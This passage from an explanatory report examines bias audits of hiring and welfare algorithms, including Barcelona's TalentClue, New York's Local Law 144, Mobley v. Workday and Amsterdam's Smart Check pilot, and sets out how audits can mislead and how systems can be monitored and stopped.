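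Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who stopped there would have reported a fair system, though the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after it sends a shortlist, so even the hiring figure may be incomplete. The shortlists themselves showed larger differences:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
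|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time jobs, and worse in full-time and better-paid ones. The salary figures probably cover only some of the records, because men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.9%, was higher than their rate in any salary band. Many shortlisted men must have been matched with vacancies that had no recorded salary.

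The largest age-related finding was that the data contain no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor who compared only selection rates would not have noticed, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

The audit also found that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody records whether analysts use these filters, which search terms they choose, or which candidates a search leaves out. The vendor told neither the agency nor the auditor how it ranks profiles. An auditor who examined only the ranking model would have missed the filters and the analysts' choices.

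The audit could not separate the several possible causes of these gaps. The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records do not give a gender. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the results as evidence of risk rather than proof that any one part of the process discriminates.

An audit's result also depends on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have narrowed the gap. But if the overall rates are midway between the men's and women's rates, the impact ratio (women's rate divided by men's) rose from about 0.7 to almost 0.9, so women's chances relative to men's improved too.

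### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The required audit covers race and sex but not age or disability, and an employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

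Few employers seem to have complied. Wright and colleagues, cited by Galdón-Clavell, checked 391 employers and found that only 5%, or about 20, had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. These results are weak evidence about the tools in use, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those with bad results have a reason to decide that it doesn't. Gerchick and colleagues, also cited by Galdón-Clavell, examined 116 published audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

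The city did little to find offenders. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff identified 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's own review had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

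A fully compliant audit can still repeat the pooling mistake. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data across positions and employers. Pymetrics would have passed an audit that used this method.

### How an audit can mislead

A client who wants a good result can often get one, without lying, by choosing what to count. If a tool passes 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the tool rejects 25% of B and only 10% of A, so members of B are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. An audit that compares pass rates is therefore easy to pass at a first screening stage that lets most people through.

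The choice of threshold has a similar effect. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |
| High | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

An auditor who tests the low threshold will pass the tool, even though an employer who interviews only the top scorers will produce adverse impact. Some of pymetrics' clients divided its recommendations into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or sorted applicants into five bands, but Bommasani and colleagues tested only the basic yes-or-no recommendation.

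Dividing the data too finely can hide a gap, just as pooling can. Suppose an employer has 50 similar positions, each with ten applicants from group A and ten from group B, and always selects six from A and four from B. Each position has too few applicants for the gap to be statistically significant (z = 0.9). When all 50 are combined, the same gap is significant (z = 6.3). Auditors should therefore test large positions separately and combine small ones that hire for the same kind of work.

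The audited version may also differ from the one in use. A vendor who can recognise an auditor's test cases could run a fairer model on them, and an honest vendor may update the model soon after the audit. The auditor can check for both by rescoring a random sample of past applicants and comparing the new scores with those the employer received at the time. The scores should match unless the vendor changed the model or its settings.

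An owner can also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one. To prevent this, a regulator can require owners to register each audit before it begins. The registration should state the groups, threshold and pass mark.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that recruit, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after launch. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a simplification package agreed in May postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Galdón-Clavell reports. Even then, providers of recruitment tools will generally assess their own compliance. The EU's rules against indirect discrimination already apply, whether or not an employer uses AI.

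In the United States, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue an employer for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Some states have strengthened their own laws, as Mills describes. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection.

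The main test of vendors' liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

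On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it only supplies software, that each customer decides which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

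Two of Workday's arguments also matter to auditors. First, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained do not include it. Missing group data can therefore obstruct an audit and also help a defendant. Second, Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact by position because this reveals bias that pooling hides. But if results vary greatly between positions, defendants can argue that applicants have too little in common to sue as a group.

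### Whether audits should be compulsory

One argument for compulsory audits is that rejected applicants know only about their own rejection, while bias shows up across thousands of decisions, and the employer or vendor holds those records. Companies with the most to hide won't volunteer for an audit, and those that do may be penalised for their openness. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access to data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Compulsory audits would also matter more now that US federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, because private claimants and state agencies would need the evidence.

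Opponents reply that a weak audit is worse than none. An employer can show the certificate to applicants, journalists and judges even if the auditor tested pooled data at a convenient threshold. Ragnedda and Ruiu's charge of "bias laundering" also applies, since a passing score makes the system's purpose look settled. Small employers may struggle to afford audits, and a large auditing industry would depend on the companies it judges. A good result also may not last. Amsterdam worked hard to make a welfare-fraud model fair but still found bias in a pilot.

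New York's experience supports the opponents' view of weak laws. It is weaker evidence about strong ones, because the city used a narrow test, let employers exempt themselves and did very little enforcement. An audit that reports each position, covers the whole hiring process and gives the regulator the underlying counts would make it much harder for an employer to pass off a bad system as fair. Connecticut's approach also reduces this risk, because an employer can present its tests as evidence, but testing does not by itself protect it from liability. On balance, compulsory audits seem worthwhile for tools that screen large numbers of people, if a regulator can check the results and order an employer to stop using a tool that fails.

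### Questions an audit report must answer

- Who paid for the audit, who chose its scope, and could the client stop or change the report?
- Which version of the system did the auditor test, with which settings and threshold, and is it the one in use?
- What does the label record, and why is it a fair stand-in for the purpose of the decision?
- Did the auditor test the system on unseen data, and from which places and times?
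- Which groups and combinations of groups did the auditor compare, how many cases did each have, and how many people's group is unknown?
- What are the selection rates and error rates for each group, with margins of error, in each position or site as well as overall?
- Which people never reached the model, and what did staff do with its output?
- What could the auditor not see, and who refused access?
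- Which results would have counted as a failure, and did the auditor set them before the test?
- What will the owner change, by what date, and who can stop the system if it doesn't?

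## Piloting, monitoring and deciding when to stop

An audit covers one version of a model at one time, so a system that passes can still fail when staff start using it on new people. This happened in Amsterdam with Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. The city looked for bias, corrected some of what it found and consulted outside experts. When it then tried the model on real applicants, it found bias against different groups.

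### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone overpaid has to repay the money.

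The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

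### Tests before launch

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by everyone in that group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate, by contrast, counts only people who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first model:

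| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. Its false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because, in these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants are labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If staff applied that label too readily to non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged more of them than the table shows.

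The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled worth investigating and more to those labelled not worth investigating, and did the reverse for Western applicants. It did not try to correct other gaps. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model.

| Stage | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
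|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model | 30% more for non-Dutch applicants, almost twice as many for non-Western ones | 14% more for men |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Almost equal | Gap against men remained |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more for women |

Reweighting had side effects even before launch. It widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, as well as the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. Better inputs can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between definitions of fairness when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

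### The live pilot

Internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags could lead to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, gives April to July.

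The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, the reverse of the first test. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the project. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

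After rejecting the Smart Check model, Amsterdam returned to relying on its caseworkers, whose errors had been skewed in the same direction as the model's. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it is better than staff at assessing applications and treats most groups more equally.

### Why the correction did not hold

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. Because over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose a score of 0.56 was correct when half of all cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of new applications did:

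odds behind the score: 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

chance that the application deserves investigation: 0.096 / 1.096 = 9%

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. A change in base rates is an obvious possible explanation, because the city's measure depends on how many people in each group deserve investigation. But the simplest version of this explanation predicts more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants, while the pilot found more among Dutch applicants. If reweighting left 14% of each group wrongly flagged, the base rates behind the first table would imply false positive rates of 35% for non-Dutch and 26% for Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same in the pilot and 90% of both groups did not need investigating, the model would wrongly flag 31%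 of all non-Dutch and 24% of all Dutch applicants.

Other explanations are possible. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021 and 2022 in ways that affected the scores. The staff who decided which flags were wrong may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference of 3.3 percentage points is within the margin of error of 3.6 points. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern, since the gap between nationalities also reversed, but both comparisons use the same applications.

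### Letting outsiders test without seeing the data

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports worked out these figures without seeing any applicant's record. The city gave them the model, its code and its documentation, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on the people scored. So the journalists wrote the tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the organisation knows of.

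The totals covered eight groupings by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. They revealed the gap for parents, which the city had missed because, its spokesperson later confirmed, it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to, for example, migrant women. Nobody can check this from the published totals because they do not cover combinations of groups.

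The journalists also had to trust officials not to alter the numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Some of its new results differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions. An owner who expects outside tests should save a fixed copy of the data and the model at every stage. An independent body could then run the code, which would remove most of the need to trust the owner.

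### How decisions shape later data

Smart Check was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, and the people it flagged would have become its next training cases. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to train or test it.

Checking one group more than another can make identical groups look different, as in the earlier example of benefit fraud, and a feedback loop can widen that difference every year. Suppose 5% of applications in both A and B contain a serious error, and a city checks 1,000 randomly chosen applications a year, 400 from A and 600 from B. Each year it moves 100 checks to the group where it found more errors.

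| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 5 | 45 |

In the fourth year, the city finds nine times as many errors in B as in A. Dividing errors by checks would show that both groups have the same error rate, 5%. This comparison is valid only if the checks within each group are random. If staff check only suspicious applications in A but check B at random, the two rates measure different things.

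Feedback also distorts testing. Suppose 100 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 60 of them, and staff notice 10 of the other 40. The records then contain 70 true cases, of which the model missed 10, so its measured false negative rate is 14% instead of the true 40%. Retraining on these records uses the 30 unnoticed cases as examples of correct applications.

Random checks break the loop, provided the owner marks them in the records and tests every new version on them. They can also expose human bias. In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias among staff plays a role.

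### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring should begin with the measures that don't require outcome data, since they give the earliest warning. The limits below are examples for a system like Smart Check. The right limits depend on how much harm an error does.

| What to track each month | What it requires | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing values | Applications only | An average or missing share changes by a fifth |
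| Share flagged, overall and by group | Applications and group records | More than 7% overall, the caseworkers' rate |
| Share wrongly flagged, by group | Completed investigations | A gap of 2 percentage points |
| True cases missed, by group | Random checks of unflagged applications | A gap of 10 percentage points |

Amsterdam's pilot would probably have breached the second limit early, because the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. The third limit is practical for small agencies because it requires investigating only the people the model flags.

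The owner should also send a random share of applications to caseworkers without using the model, so that it can keep comparing the model with the process it replaced. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam could no longer make this comparison during the pilot because the model had fully taken over the screening. However, according to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person was reviewing each application at the same time.

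Complaints cannot replace these counts. From 2021 to 2023, Amsterdam's welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Since 2020, the city has registered only four complaints whose description mentions discrimination. An applicant can complain about a rude official, but someone investigated without good reason cannot see how often the same thing happens to others.

### How long detection takes

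Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, a group makes up 5% of them, and 10% of its members are true cases:

1,000 × 5% × 10% = 5 true cases a month

500 / 5 = 100 months, or more than eight years

The owner will probably have replaced the model several times by then. After ten months, with 50 true cases, the margin of error for a false negative rate of 20% is still about 11 percentage points. If the model misses 20% of true cases in this group and 10% elsewhere, the owner probably won't be able to tell the gap from chance.

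Selection rates take less time to measure because everyone counts towards them. If the model flags 20% of the group and 10% of everyone else, about three months of data will usually be enough to show the difference. False positive rates also take less time to measure than false negative rates when true cases are rare. The same group includes 45 people a month who are not true cases, so reaching 500 takes about 11 months, if somebody establishes the outcomes.

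An owner can shorten the wait by pooling results with other organisations that use the same version in the same way. Checking more people from the small group would also help, but it would mean extra investigations of the people monitoring is meant to protect. Re-examining their files without contacting them, as Amsterdam did before its pilot, avoids most of this burden. Staff should also read individual errors closely, because a single case can reveal a broken input long before it shows up in the statistics.

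Testing every month makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many groups does. Even with no real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A team can therefore set a lower limit that triggers a closer look and a higher one that triggers suspension.

### Deciding when to stop

Amsterdam judged its pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers. As described in the Pulitzer Center article, neither criterion had a numerical threshold, so the project team could conclude that the results justified another year of work while Groot Wassink concluded that he could not defend the system.

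A written stopping rule should name the person who can suspend the system and a deputy, both from outside the team that built it. They need the power to act before anyone knows what caused a gap between groups, since explaining a gap can take much longer than finding it. They also need a working alternative to the system, which means keeping enough trained caseworkers.

Reasons to stop using a model include crossing a harm limit and failing to beat the alternatives. The second applies even if the model is fair, because a useless investigation still burdens someone. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, suggests testing whether a selection rule finds more violations than the same number of random checks. Under the Dutch legal test that Weerts describes, an owner may have to choose a less discriminatory alternative even if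 it is marginally more expensive or works slightly less well.

The stopping rule must also cover cases where monitoring is inconclusive. Stopping only after the owner proves a gap can leave a small group suffering for years, so this rule is more suitable when an error merely sends an unnecessary reminder. When a wrong flag can lead to a home visit or delay someone's income, it is more suitable to let permission expire unless the owner proves that the gap is small, although the system may then never qualify for use on small groups. After stopping a system, the owner must still review the decisions people made with its help.

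### Three conclusions from the same evidence

Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check after nearly 1,600 applications, which can be seen as a success for careful testing. By contrast, a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. But Smart Check had passed its tests before launch, so the city discovered the problem by using the model on people who needed money. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, had objected in advance. It called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

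Amsterdam's approach looks better when compared with the work of its caseworkers than when judged by its result. The caseworkers had never had to pass a bias test, and the city discovered their errors only because it needed a benchmark for the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it restored a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. One answer is that a faulty model repeats its mistake in every application, while caseworkers differ from one another. That is a reason to be strict with models, but it does not justify leaving caseworkers untested. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

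Weerts also concludes that fairness methods often fail because they ignore the cause of a gap between groups. Unequal error rates can come from too little data, faulty labels or real inequality, and a method that only equalises the rates treats all three alike. If past decisions were prejudiced, it cannot identify which ones were wrong. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and none used such methods. Smart Check is consistent with this argument, since reweighting changed how much each nationality's labels counted without correcting any of them, but it does not prove the argument because the cause of the reversal is unknown.

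The same causes affect caseworkers. If confusing forms lead people with poor Dutch to make more mistakes, a simpler form will help them whoever does the screening. In its 2024 letter, the city accepted that it cannot prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some, and said it would simplify its welfare rules. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts said that preventing fraud might be a better use of money than an expensive detection system, but that it should be possible to use algorithms in some cases if organisations do the work properly.

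The third conclusion is that governments should not use such systems at all. De Zwart called Smart Check "fundamentally a bad idea" that no technical correction could fix, and Amnesty International wants the Dutch government to stop using algorithms for purposes such as fraud detection. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission created partly in response to the childcare scandal, recommends that government stop data-driven profiling. The commission argues that the data reflect past selective checks and that there is often no evidence of any benefit. Government could instead check people at random or check everyone. Safeguards may not win over the people affected, since a study summarised in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in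 AI.

Combining a ban on models with random checks avoids the biases of both models and caseworkers, so it does more than restore the old process. But random checks mean investigating more people for each error found. With a fraud rate of 3%, finding 30 cases takes about 1,000 random checks. If 40% of the cases caseworkers pick contain a problem, finding 30 takes 75 checks. Checking everyone can also be intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home. Random selection is therefore easiest to defend when the check is light, such as a second look at the paperwork.

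The commission adds that if government continues profiling, it must show beforehand that the profiling has no discriminatory effect, and keep monitoring it. For small groups, the arithmetic above makes this requirement close to a ban. An early test will be DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which is building a new system after its fraud checks disproportionately targeted students with a migration background. The government has apologised and repaid the fines. The education minister has promised an independent review before the new system is introduced, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

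On this evidence, random checks are the better default for deciding whom to suspect, at least until a model beats them in a trial that harms nobody. The case against using models to find people who are owed help is weaker. De Zwart suggested building a model to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. According to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, Amsterdam has used a tool since July 2025 to identify qualifying requests for tax relief, and staff make the final decision. Such a tool can still overlook one group more than another, so it needs the same counts by group.
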